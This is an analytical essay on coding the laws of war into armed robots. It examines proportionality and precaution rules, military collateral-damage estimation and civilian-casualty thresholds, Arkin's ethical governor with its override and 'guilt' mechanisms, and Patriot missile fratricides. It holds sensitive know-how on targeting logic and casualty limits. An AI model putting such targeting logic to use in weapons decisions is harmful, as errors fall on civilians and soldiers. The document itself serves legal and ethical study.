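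The test leaves a lot of room for judgment. Aaron O'Connell, a retired Marine colonel, told Michigan Public (2023) that the hypothetical reasonable person has to decide whether 20, 200 or 2,000 deaths are acceptable, and called it "a pretty loose standard". The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a column that defends Israeli practice, also describes the rule as inherently amorphous and notes that no manual fixes how much civilian risk is reasonable for each type of target. O'Connell somewhat overstates the looseness. Reasonable commanders disagree about the middle of the range, but hardly any would destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry. A programmer can code the extremes without much controversy, but most of the hard decisions in a town lie between them.

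### Precautions: do what is feasible

Article 57 sets out the longest and most practical of the duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

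Parts of the laws of war look almost like a software specification. Software can choose the smallest warhead that will destroy a given vehicle, and it can repeat its checks until the moment of firing. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) gives an example from a US targeting manual in which an armoured vehicle is parked at a school. A Hellfire missile would destroy the vehicle and spare the school, while a 450-kilogram bomb could destroy both. A program can choose between them using a table of blast effects.

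The word "feasible" is hard to code. Quéguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, considers the precautions clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording, which he says allows for inevitable mistakes and misjudgements. What is feasible depends on the time available, the equipment to hand and the danger to the attacker. The duty to take precautions could therefore be stricter for robots, which can often wait for a better look when a soldier in the open could not.

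### Why exceptions don't turn a standard into a rule

Laws can be rules, such as "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour", or standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In 1992 the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a judge gives a standard much of its content afterwards, when the facts are known. A machine's decision rule needs its content beforehand, so it can readily include a no-fire zone around a hospital but not the ban on excessive harm.

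Adding exceptions to a simple rule may improve it, but the exceptions cover only situations that somebody thought of, and the standard also governs the rest. "Fire at anyone holding a rifle", for example, might need exceptions for people with raised hands, people lying still, and medics carrying a patient's weapon. Exceptions often bring in new standards as well. Article 13, which seems to complete the hospital rule, depends on a "reasonable" time limit, set "whenever appropriate". Two exceptions can also apply at once and require opposite actions, and then somebody has to judge which matters more.

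A rule can still keep a machine within a standard if it is stricter than the standard in every case. For example, a robot might be allowed to fire only when the expected harm to civilians and their property is zero. Zero expected harm cannot be excessive, so nobody has to weigh it against military advantage, and proportionality becomes a prediction about who and what is nearby. The robot will pass up many lawful attacks, and an army may find it useless in a town, but the laws of war rarely oblige anyone to shoot. For distinction, the only equivalent rule is never to fire at people, which is close to what the ICRC recommends for autonomous weapon systems.

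### One rifle, two people

Suppose an armed robot watches a farmhouse at dusk. A man with a rifle stands near the door. He drops the rifle, and a second person comes out and picks it up.

Before anything falls, the robot's user needs to know who the man is. If he wears an enemy uniform, he is a combatant and she may order an attack on him. If he wears ordinary clothes, he may be a guerrilla on his way to an ambush or a farmer worried about thieves, and in case of doubt he counts as a civilian. The effect of dropping the rifle depends on his status and on what he does next:

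| What the man does | If he is an enemy soldier | If he is a civilian who has just been shooting at troops |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the rifle and raises his hands | Protected, because he is surrendering | Protected |
| Drops the rifle and collapses, badly wounded | Protected, if he can no longer defend himself | Protected |
| Drops the rifle and runs for the house | Still a target, since flight is not surrender | Still a target on the ICRC's reading while he is returning from the attack, but protected afterwards |
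| Drops the rifle and reaches for a grenade | Still a target | Still a target |

The second person is harder to judge. She may intend to continue the fight, in which case picking up the rifle is preparation for a hostile act and she can lose her protection at once. She may be putting it out of a child's reach. She may be a nurse taking a weapon from a wounded patient, which Article 13 expressly allows for in medical units. Her first movement is the same in all three cases. A robot whose rule is "a person holding a rifle is a target" would stop treating the man as a target when he let go, and might then shoot his wife even if she was only moving the rifle away from a child.

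The house is a dwelling, so attackers must presume it is not in military use. A shot fired from its window would overturn that presumption, but a man running inside would not necessarily do so.

If the man is a soldier running for the door, the user may attack him, but the woman is now a metre from him and is presumably a civilian. Whether her likely death would be excessive depends on what stopping him would achieve. He could be a sniper who has pinned down a company all afternoon or a conscript who no longer wants to fight. Precautions could include waiting a few seconds, firing a single aimed shot instead of a grenade, and calling out through a loudspeaker. If the woman lays the rifle on the ground and steps back, the user no longer has a reason to attack her.

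Soldiers get such cases wrong too, and the law tolerates reasonable mistakes. When a robot gets one wrong, lawyers have to ask whether the earlier decision to activate it beside an inhabited house was reasonable.

### The numbers militaries already use

Commanders cannot debate proportionality at length during a battle. According to Lawfare, they need rules they can apply quickly and reliably under the stress of combat, which is partly why the United States and its allies adopted numerical limits in Iraq and Afghanistan. Collateral damage estimation predicts how much harm a planned strike will do to civilians and their property. The non-combatant casualty value (NCV) is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior.

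The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes an estimate with up to five levels. The analyst looks up in a table how far away a given weapon can cause harm, then draws a hazard area around the aim point. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst goes up a level and refines the calculation, for example by changing the fuse setting or accounting for the type of construction nearby. At level five, the analyst estimates casualties from tables of population density and weapon effects. If the estimate exceeds the NCV, it is classed as "high" and the target is treated as sensitive.

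Most of this method for estimating civilian harm is easy to code, and the Pentagon has had software for it for years. But the method doesn't estimate military advantage, which is the other side of the proportionality comparison. France's joint doctrine centre, the CICDE (2014), presents its own version as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the estimate also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. In Mosul in March 2017, for example, an American bomb aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building killed more than 100 civilians. The military's investigation attributed most of the destruction to explosives that Islamic State had placed there. The investigating officer concluded, according to Defense Daily, that the commander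 would not have approved the strike had he known how many people were inside.

The most important gap for armed ground vehicles is that the 2015 instruction does not require an estimate of civilian harm for direct-fire ground weapons. Its examples include a tank's 120-millimetre gun, a 25-millimetre cannon and a heavy machine gun. The danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds land, not from a large warhead. The crew must still consider distinction and proportionality themselves. So the best-developed method for quantifying civilian harm does not apply to the guns a ground robot is most likely to carry.

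The history of the NCV also gives reason not to treat it as the law in numerical form. Drinkall describes it as an internal threshold for approval, not a legal standard, with values of 30 in Iraq in 2003 and 35 in Afghanistan in 2008. He writes about it in the present tense, but a Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department stopped using such values in 2018 because it had found them neither effective nor useful. The department still estimates casualties without the cut-off, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists a worksheet for doing so.

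Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traces the cut-off to the first night of the Afghan war in October 2001, when a lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could identify the four people around him. He says commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance so they could settle such arguments quickly. Later, against Islamic State, the value for most targets was zero for a long time. When Gersten needed more, he telephoned the head of US Central Command and asked for, say, 15. He recalls always being told to do what he thought best. A person still made the judgment, and the cut-off was used to determine who had to make it.

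Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, believes lower values reduced harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that a limit of zero goes far beyond the law and gives the enemy time to commit more atrocities. Both could be right, but neither claim is easy to check because the military did not compare its predictions with actual deaths, according to Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst. He used old census figures when he picked targets in Iraq in 2003.

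A fixed limit on civilian deaths can also loosen restraint. Common Dreams, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on junior Hamas fighters or minor sites. The limit was over 100 for some senior leaders. Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024) reports similar figures from six unnamed intelligence officers interviewed by the magazine +972. According to Daily Sabah's account of the New York Times investigation, the army often estimated the civilians at risk with a crude statistical model based mainly on mobile phone use, and it halved the limit for low-level targets from November 2023.

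People gave these orders, so they are not evidence about autonomous weapon systems. But a machine would need the same kind of number, which is flawed because it gives every junior fighter the same value, whatever he is doing that day. According to The Cipher Brief's defence of Israel, an individual enemy's value varies substantially with his function and with the rest of the operation. If that is true, no single figure for a class of targets can replace the proportionality judgment.

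### Lawful in some places or in none?

According to *Warfare (2026)*, a short overview of autonomous weapons, both legal camps start from the condition that an army may use such a weapon only if the weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and take account of context. Whether machines can do this is disputed.

Michael Schmitt, an American professor of the law of war, argued in 2013 that many battlefields contain few or no civilians, so an autonomous weapon could lawfully hunt tanks in remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. Where civilians are present, he suggested, people could set a conservative limit on expected civilian harm in advance. Sassòli also thinks lawful use is possible, though he doubts that a machine could apply proportionality without constant updates on the military plans that determine how much a target matters.

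*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, took the opposite view, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon could not comply because proportionality requires human judgment and no programmer can prepare for every situation. Others rely on the treaty's wording. Drinkall, for example, reads Article 57 as requiring that humans plan and decide an attack and be able to intervene in it. But the article does not require a separate human decision for each target, and its clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must cancel it. It does address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in 1977 surely had people in mind, but a commander who activates a weapon for one hour in one valley has also made a plan and a decision.

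The argument that coding is impossible is strong if the machine has to make the judgment. It is weaker if the commander has already made the judgment and confined the weapon so tightly that nothing is left to weigh, as in Schmitt's desert example. His suggestion of a preset limit for areas with civilians is less convincing because it has the same defect as the NCV. A village street full of armed and unarmed people still requires judgment during the attack, and no lawyer has shown how a commander could settle it beforehand.

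Confinement also has to last as long as the weapon is active, because the legality of an attack depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. A desert road that carries only tanks at noon, when the commander activates the weapon, may carry refugees by four.

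## How does the ethical governor decide whether a robot may fire?

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his ethical governor to test each proposed shot against coded rules. The check has to be repeated before each shot because circumstances can change after a commander activates the weapon. According to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first program that reasoned explicitly about ethics.

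The US Army Research Office gave the project $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project was "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype built in MissionLab, a robot simulator. It was tried on an imaginary uncrewed aircraft, but the same checks could also apply to a ground robot's gun. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The software sits between the program that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It can block or alter an attack but never starts one. Arkin and his co-authors call it a "deliberate bottleneck" that forces a second check on the decision to attack.

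### Turning a law into a constraint

The prototype stores each rule as a constraint, a short record with several fields. One field marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation, and another gives its origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement. A switch turns the rule on or off for a mission. A brief description and a longer text explain the rule to people, and a class such as "discrimination" or "proportionality" helps the software put the rules in order. The last field, the logical form, is a statement that is true or false in the current situation.

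The worked example is a prohibition from the laws of war, whose text bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. In its logical form, the robot may not fire if it has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions must be true for the prohibition to apply.

The code is stricter than the text it came from, because it protects an enemy soldier standing beside a landmark as well as the landmark itself. This errs on the side of obeying the law, as a no-fire zone around a hospital does. Somebody still has to decide how many metres count as near and supply a map of the landmarks.

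Two databases store the constraints. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war and from standing orders. These rarely change, and editing the stored laws of war requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Every obligation to fire comes from these rules, because the laws of war contain only prohibitions.

### The order of the checks

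Before testing a constraint, the software must establish which statements are true. A component called the evidence generator combines sensor readings, maps and mission data. It writes statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" to a shared memory called the evidence blackboard. A kill zone is an area where the mission orders allow attacks. For each possible target, the robot's perception system supplies a category, such as combatant, and a certainty level. Planners set the minimum certainty before the mission. The software recalculates the evidence each time the robot proposes an attack, so it can account for newly arrived refugees if the sensors detect them.

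The checks run only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility. They come in a fixed order:

1. **Identification.** The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it holds fire and may manoeuvre to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** Every prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the shot.
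3. **Obligations.** At least one obligation to fire must be true. If none is, the robot carries on with its mission.
4. **Proportionality.** The software must find a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within a limit.

When a prohibition blocks a shot, the software shows the operator which one, so that a person or the robot's own planner can try something else. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take him prisoner, but the algorithm includes no method for recognising a surrender.

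The third check goes beyond the law, which lets a soldier attack any lawful target but seldom requires it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot should kill only when its orders oblige it to. This rules out opportunistic attacks on unlisted targets, but it also removes the freedom to show mercy. A human sniper may let a fleeing conscript go, but the robot must fire if its orders require it to engage enemy soldiers in the zone and no prohibition applies.

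Missing information can either prevent a shot or allow one. If the robot has not identified a man as a soldier, it holds fire. If it has not identified the building behind him as a clinic, no statement about a clinic reaches the blackboard, so the prohibition stays false and the robot fires. A more cautious design would require evidence that no protected site is nearby, but a robot in a town might then hardly ever fire.

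### How the software weighs harm against military need

The proportionality check begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software goes through the positions from which that weapon could destroy it and discards any that would violate a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates "carnage", a combined measure of casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the least. If that amount is acceptable for the target, the search ends. If not, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

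The estimates rely on a table of weapon characteristics. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, which the authors call hypothetical:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
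| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In every row, the radius for civilians is twice the radius for combatants. This looks like a safety margin, though the paper doesn't explain it. The circles suit bombs better than bullets. A round from a ground robot's gun can miss and hit a house far beyond the target, which a circle with a half-foot radius around the aim point doesn't account for.

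A second table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable. It rates each target's military necessity, meaning how much its destruction matters to the mission, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Expected collateral damage is rated none, low, medium or high. At necessity level 1, the robot may fire only if the expected damage is none. Level 2 allows up to low damage, levels 3 and 4 up to medium, and level 5 up to high.

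### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and his co-authors worked through two simulated attacks in detail. In both, the aircraft searches for enemy forces along a set route and may attack them only inside two kill zones. For the demonstration, the program that chooses the aircraft's actions proposes attacking every enemy it identifies, so the governor is the only check on its attacks.

In the first scenario, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. It is based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The evidence generator produces four relevant statements: the target is in the kill zone, the robot has identified it, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The last statement triggers the cultural-property prohibition, so the software blocks the attack at the second check, reports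 the reason, and does not go on to select a weapon.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stands in the other kill zone with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, and the mission contains an obligation to attack enemy convoys, so the software moves to the proportionality check. It selects a GBU-12 bomb and tests release positions. One would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out. Positions that would damage the flats are also unacceptable, because the target isn't important enough to justify that damage. The software then finds a position that damages neither building, and the attack goes ahead. The authors acknowledge that the attack may kill the people in the taxi.

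In these two scenarios, a cemetery gives nearby fighters more protection than a hospital does. The prototype bans attacks on targets near a cultural landmark, such as the cemetery, but near a hospital it rules out only the release positions that would damage the building. People inside could be hurt even if the building isn't damaged. By the paper's figures, a ward 600 feet from the bomb is outside the radius for structural damage but well inside the one for civilian casualties.

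The search method may also be the only reason the taxi's occupants are in danger. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two bombs, and a Hellfire's radius for civilian casualties is 20 feet. If the taxi was farther away than that, a missile would have spared it. But the algorithm tries the bomb first and stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. It finds the least harmful position for that weapon without checking whether another would do less harm.

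A commander could seriously object that a single Hellfire has only a 20 per cent chance of success, but four would have about a 59 per cent chance if each shot were independent. The legal duty to take precautions calls for at least making that comparison. So does the principle, which Arkin and his co-authors adopt from the philosopher Michael Walzer, that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian deaths and not merely avoid intending them. Changing the algorithm to compare all the weapons would be easy, but somebody would have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for each life saved.

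### What the necessity table leaves open

The most important inputs to the proportionality check come from people. The authors chose the values in the table's cells and describe them as "purely hypothetical". Arkin said in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns the military necessity of a target. The software receives that rating as a number from 1 to 5 and looks up the answer in the table, so it doesn't work out for itself how much a convoy matters.

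Levels 3 and 4 are identical, and the authors don't explain why. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If a harmless attack is always acceptable, and any level that allows medium damage also allows low damage, only four different rows are possible, so at least two of the five levels must match. That doesn't explain why 3 and 4 match rather than, say, 1 and 2. An officer who raises a target from 3 to 4 may wrongly think she has given the robot more latitude.

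The description of the convoy scenario is also inconsistent. It first rates the necessity of targets in the area as "relatively low", level 2, and later as "moderate". If moderate means level 3, the robot may cause medium damage instead of only low damage. The paper gives no number of deaths for low or medium damage, so a reader cannot tell whether the difference would have changed the result. If the deaths in the taxi count as low damage, the table would allow the strike on the convoy at either level, but it would forbid the strike at level 1.

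The table's top row is the hardest to defend. At level 5 the robot may cause high damage, and because the table has no higher category, no amount of civilian harm is excessive unless a separate prohibition applies. The US military's old non-combatant casualty value was also crude, but a strike expected to exceed it needed a more senior officer's approval.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could perform the reasoning needed to judge proportionality. The prototype doesn't contradict this, because people do the difficult reasoning when they fill in the table's cells and grade the targets. The table could still be useful because people can inspect it and argue about it before a battle, which they can't do with a tired officer's judgment during one. But it needs entries that somebody is prepared to defend, and the prototype's developers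 did not try to supply them.

### Can the robot tell who is who?

Arkin and his co-authors call it "a major assumption" that a robot can identify targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty. In a later paper, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner concede that this is beyond the state of the art "in most situations". They expect robots to do better than people eventually, because robots can process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and share information across a network.

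Neither scenario tests the assumption. The simulator gives the software a gathering of enemy soldiers and a convoy, both already correctly identified. The demonstrations show that the checks run as intended on correct facts, but not how often the facts would be correct.

A single misidentification can get past all four checks. Suppose the perception system labels a farmer with a spade as a soldier, with a certainty above the threshold, so he passes the first check. He is not near a mosque or a clinic, so no prohibition applies. The orders oblige the robot to attack enemy soldiers in the zone, so he passes the third check as well. The proportionality check then counts no civilian harm from killing him, because the system has labeled him a soldier.

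*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure correct classification where fighters wear no uniforms, which is difficult even for people. Arkin's answer, in the interview with Weng, is to confine the robot to narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, in intense fighting between states, and to keep it out of counter-insurgency. Uniforms and front lines make identification easier, but the group's own cemetery scenario comes from a counter-insurgency. Clearing a building limits where the robot operates, but the robot still has only a second or two to tell whether it has found a soldier, a family or a man trying to surrender behind a door.

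### Signing for the robot and overriding it

The governor is one of four ethical components in Arkin's design. Ethical behavioural control builds restrictions into the program that proposes attacks, so fewer bad proposals reach the governor. The other two are the responsibility advisor, which deals with the people in charge, and the ethical adaptor, which reacts to mistakes.

The responsibility advisor takes an operator through five steps before a mission. She enters her name, military identity number and latest training date, and the software checks whether she is authorised. She chooses a mission that a superior has already approved. The software then shows her each obligation to fire in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and she has to accept the obligations one at a time. It also shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her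 name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, people can override the governor in either direction. The operator can stop a shot without anyone else's approval. Two authorised people must each send a separate message to force a shot that the governor has blocked. The software lists the rules they are about to break and reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it might be wiser to omit the second kind of override, so that the system could only err on the side of not firing.

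The logic for combining the governor's decision with the operator's has a flaw if taken literally, because an override reverses the governor's setting. If the governor permits a shot and the operator overrides it, the weapon does not fire. But if new evidence then leads the governor to withdraw permission while the override is still on, the override now permits the shot. The two-person requirement should prevent this, but only if the software treats stopping a shot and forcing one as separate commands.

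Overrides also need a working link. If the enemy jams it, the governor's stored rules still work, but the operator can't stop a shot, and the robot no longer receives fresh intelligence from the military network.

The group implemented only part of the responsibility advisor. To test it, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and checked that the right warnings appeared for two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other came from video of an Apache helicopter firing on three men who were planting a bomb. Two died, and the crew then received an order to kill the third, who was wounded. The advisor correctly displayed the relevant duties towards prisoners. The group left it to later experiments to test whether real operators would read the warnings or click through them.

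The advisor is also Arkin's reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that using fully autonomous robots is unethical because nobody could justly be blamed for their war crimes. Arkin and colleagues answer that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage. The signature establishes who accepted responsibility, but it gives that person no control over a perception system that mistakes a farmer for a soldier, so Sparrow's complaint about fairness largely stands.

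### Simulated guilt

The ethical adaptor reduces a robot's access to weapons when its attacks do more harm than predicted. It does this with a number that Arkin's group calls guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the software compares the damage with its forecast. The number rises if the damage was significantly worse, or if a person criticises the robot's conduct. The number can't fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes.

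Arkin and colleagues adapted the calculation from a psychological model of when people feel guilty. The software multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds up the results and scales the total by the importance of the mission:

- each friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one takes the robot to the maximum;
- each civilian casualty has a weight of 1;
- civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed have a weight of 50, based on the size of the misjudgment;
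- excess damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25 on the same basis.

The scaling factor is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The paper describes all the weights as arbitrary placeholders.

In one example, an uncrewed helicopter on a mission of medium importance drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian harm. Troops nearby then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. The software calculates a score of 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. This exceeds the limit for the most destructive weapons, so the software disables the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted. The score reaches 100, and the software disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until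 people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the restriction.

The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and errors in the forecast account for the rest. If the software had predicted both deaths and found them acceptable, the comparison would have registered no violation. "Guilt" is therefore a misleading name, because the score measures how wrong the predictions were.

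As an alarm, it is one of the more sensible parts of the design. Two bad forecasts in a row suggest that the weapon figures or the sensors are wrong, and the weapons can be taken away before anyone knows which. But it works only after people have died and somebody has counted them. In the example, friendly troops found the bodies, but a robot operating alone twelve kilometres inside enemy territory might never receive a count.

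### Critics from both sides

Some critics think the governor would be too weak to restrain an army. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself, but an army has a reason to switch the governor off if it stops a robot from firing at a valuable target. Matthias also objects that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and morality, and leaves no room for conscience or dissent.

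Arkin told Communications of the ACM that armies have their own reasons to obey the law. Violations can bring war-crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and turn the local population hostile. These incentives are weakest when an army is losing or expects nobody to find out. The two-person override would leave a record for investigators, but the same army would have to keep the override intact.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes the opposite complaint, that the governor is a bottleneck which could block many lawful attacks and make a weapon useless to the military. It adds that the governor can't learn. Arkin accepts both as deliberate design choices. He told Weng that his group kept learning out of the military version because it feared a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field.

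He also uses the absence of learning to answer an earlier argument by Matthias, that operators can't fairly be held responsible for machines whose behaviour they can't predict. The governor's rules are readable and don't change during a mission. That answer works for the rules but much less well for the robot as a whole, because the component that labels a shape "combatant" would today almost certainly be machine-learned.

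Klincewicz (2015) asks in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* how the robot would know which facts matter. He borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which a robot has to rescue a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and explodes. Engineers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Klincewicz argues that a robot with an ethical governor would either freeze like the second robot or act rashly like the first.

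The prototype wouldn't freeze, because it checks a finite list of statements and stops. It would be rash in Klincewicz's sense, since it ignores everything nobody thought to put on the list. He expects any fix to require very complex software, which would have more bugs and so more openings for hackers. This is a good reason to keep the governor small, but it isn't decisive against having one, because a robot without a governor would need the same complex software to find its targets and would be just as open to attack.

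### Other logics and later governors

Arkin did not claim to be the first to use logic in this way. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, proposed a general method for building ethically correct robots using deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In their scheme, a robot acts only if it can prove that its ethical code permits the action.

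The governor's prototype uses a simpler logic, in which "prohibition" and "obligation" are just labels on a record. If the orders require an attack that the law forbids, the software doesn't detect the contradiction. It tests the prohibitions first and never reaches the order. A deontic system could detect the conflict before the mission, in time to correct the orders. Arkin and colleagues consider the simpler logic sufficient because the laws of war state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. The laws are clear about hospitals and monuments but not about what counts as "excessive" harm, which a more powerful logic wouldn't clarify either.

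British researchers have used prediction instead of lists of rules. Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" simulates what would happen after each possible action and filters out the harmful ones. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) combines this approach with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. For an armed robot, such a proof could rule out programming errors like the one with the override, but it would not establish that the person in front of the robot is a soldier.

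Arkin's group adapted the governor for health care. A 2017 version monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and the robot steps in when, for example, one of them starts to shout. This governor's rules come from occupational therapy instead of the laws of war.

Several designs from 2026 continue this civilian work:

- *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports tests in simulation and on a real humanoid robot for rehabilitation support. A separate subsystem enforced the ethical rules while the robot was running, with negligible extra computing time. Speed is therefore unlikely to be what stops a governor from working.
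- *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of risk with a check against explicit rules, for robots that handle objects.
- *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time, with a running total called "mechanical guilt". It presents this as an advance on governors that assess one action at a time. That is fair to the governor itself, but Arkin's ethical adaptor was already keeping a running total in 2009.

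None of these systems controls a weapon, and there is no public record of an army fielding Arkin's governor or a successor. Armies seldom publish their targeting software, so one may be in use. Arkin told Weng that he never intended the prototype for the field. In his 2007 design report, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He reported to the Army in September 2009, in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, that the project had met all its goals. He said of such projects that "you just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback".

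## Can a vehicle's sensors supply the facts the rules need?

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft. It found that the battery's crew fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The rule that a battery may defend itself against an incoming missile was sound, but the crew wrongly believed they were facing one.

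An armed vehicle could fail in the same way even if engineers had coded the laws of war perfectly. To apply those laws, it would have to work out people's status and intentions, and whether they are surrendering, from sensor measurements of shape, heat, movement and emissions.

| What the sensor measures | What software can infer | What the rule asks |
|---|---|---|
| A long, thin shape in someone's hands | It is probably a rifle | Is this person a combatant, or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting? |
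| Heat from an engine | The vehicle ran recently | Does the enemy still use it, or has the crew given it up? |
| Two raised arms | The posture matches a known signal | Does this person intend to surrender? |
| A radar signal | The transmitter is of a certain type | Whose is it? |
| Something approaching fast | It may hit the vehicle soon | Is it an attack? |

Better cameras and more training images make the inferences in the middle column more reliable. They help much less with the questions in the right column, because the answers are often not visible. For example, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a reconnaissance drone whose thermal camera helps operators judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. A cold engine is evidence that a vehicle has been abandoned,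 but a crew waiting in ambush also switches its engine off. Soldiers have the same difficulty and use context to help them judge, such as where the front line ran that morning or what a man is shouting.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In early April 2003, a Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three. One of the two friendly aircraft shot down had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, and the other for a ballistic missile.

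The board found that the electronic system aircraft use to identify themselves to their own side had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars. Their operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

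If the Patriots' targets were those nine missiles and two friendly jets, nearly one target in five was friendly. The error rate looks far lower when measured per sortie, because two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The record for anti-radiation missiles was worse. A press account in the AI Incident Database reports that nobody fired an anti-radiation missile at coalition ground systems during the war, so every identification of one was false.

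The board recommended more operator control, and SpaceNews summarised its finding as too much autonomy. Autonomy is only part of the explanation, though. According to the same account, the crew that shot down the Tornado was inexperienced and had no direct contact with its battalion headquarters. An operator who sees the software's wrong label and has nobody to ask may well make the same mistake. She improves the decision only if she has information the software lacks, for instance that the enemy has not been firing anti-radiation missiles.

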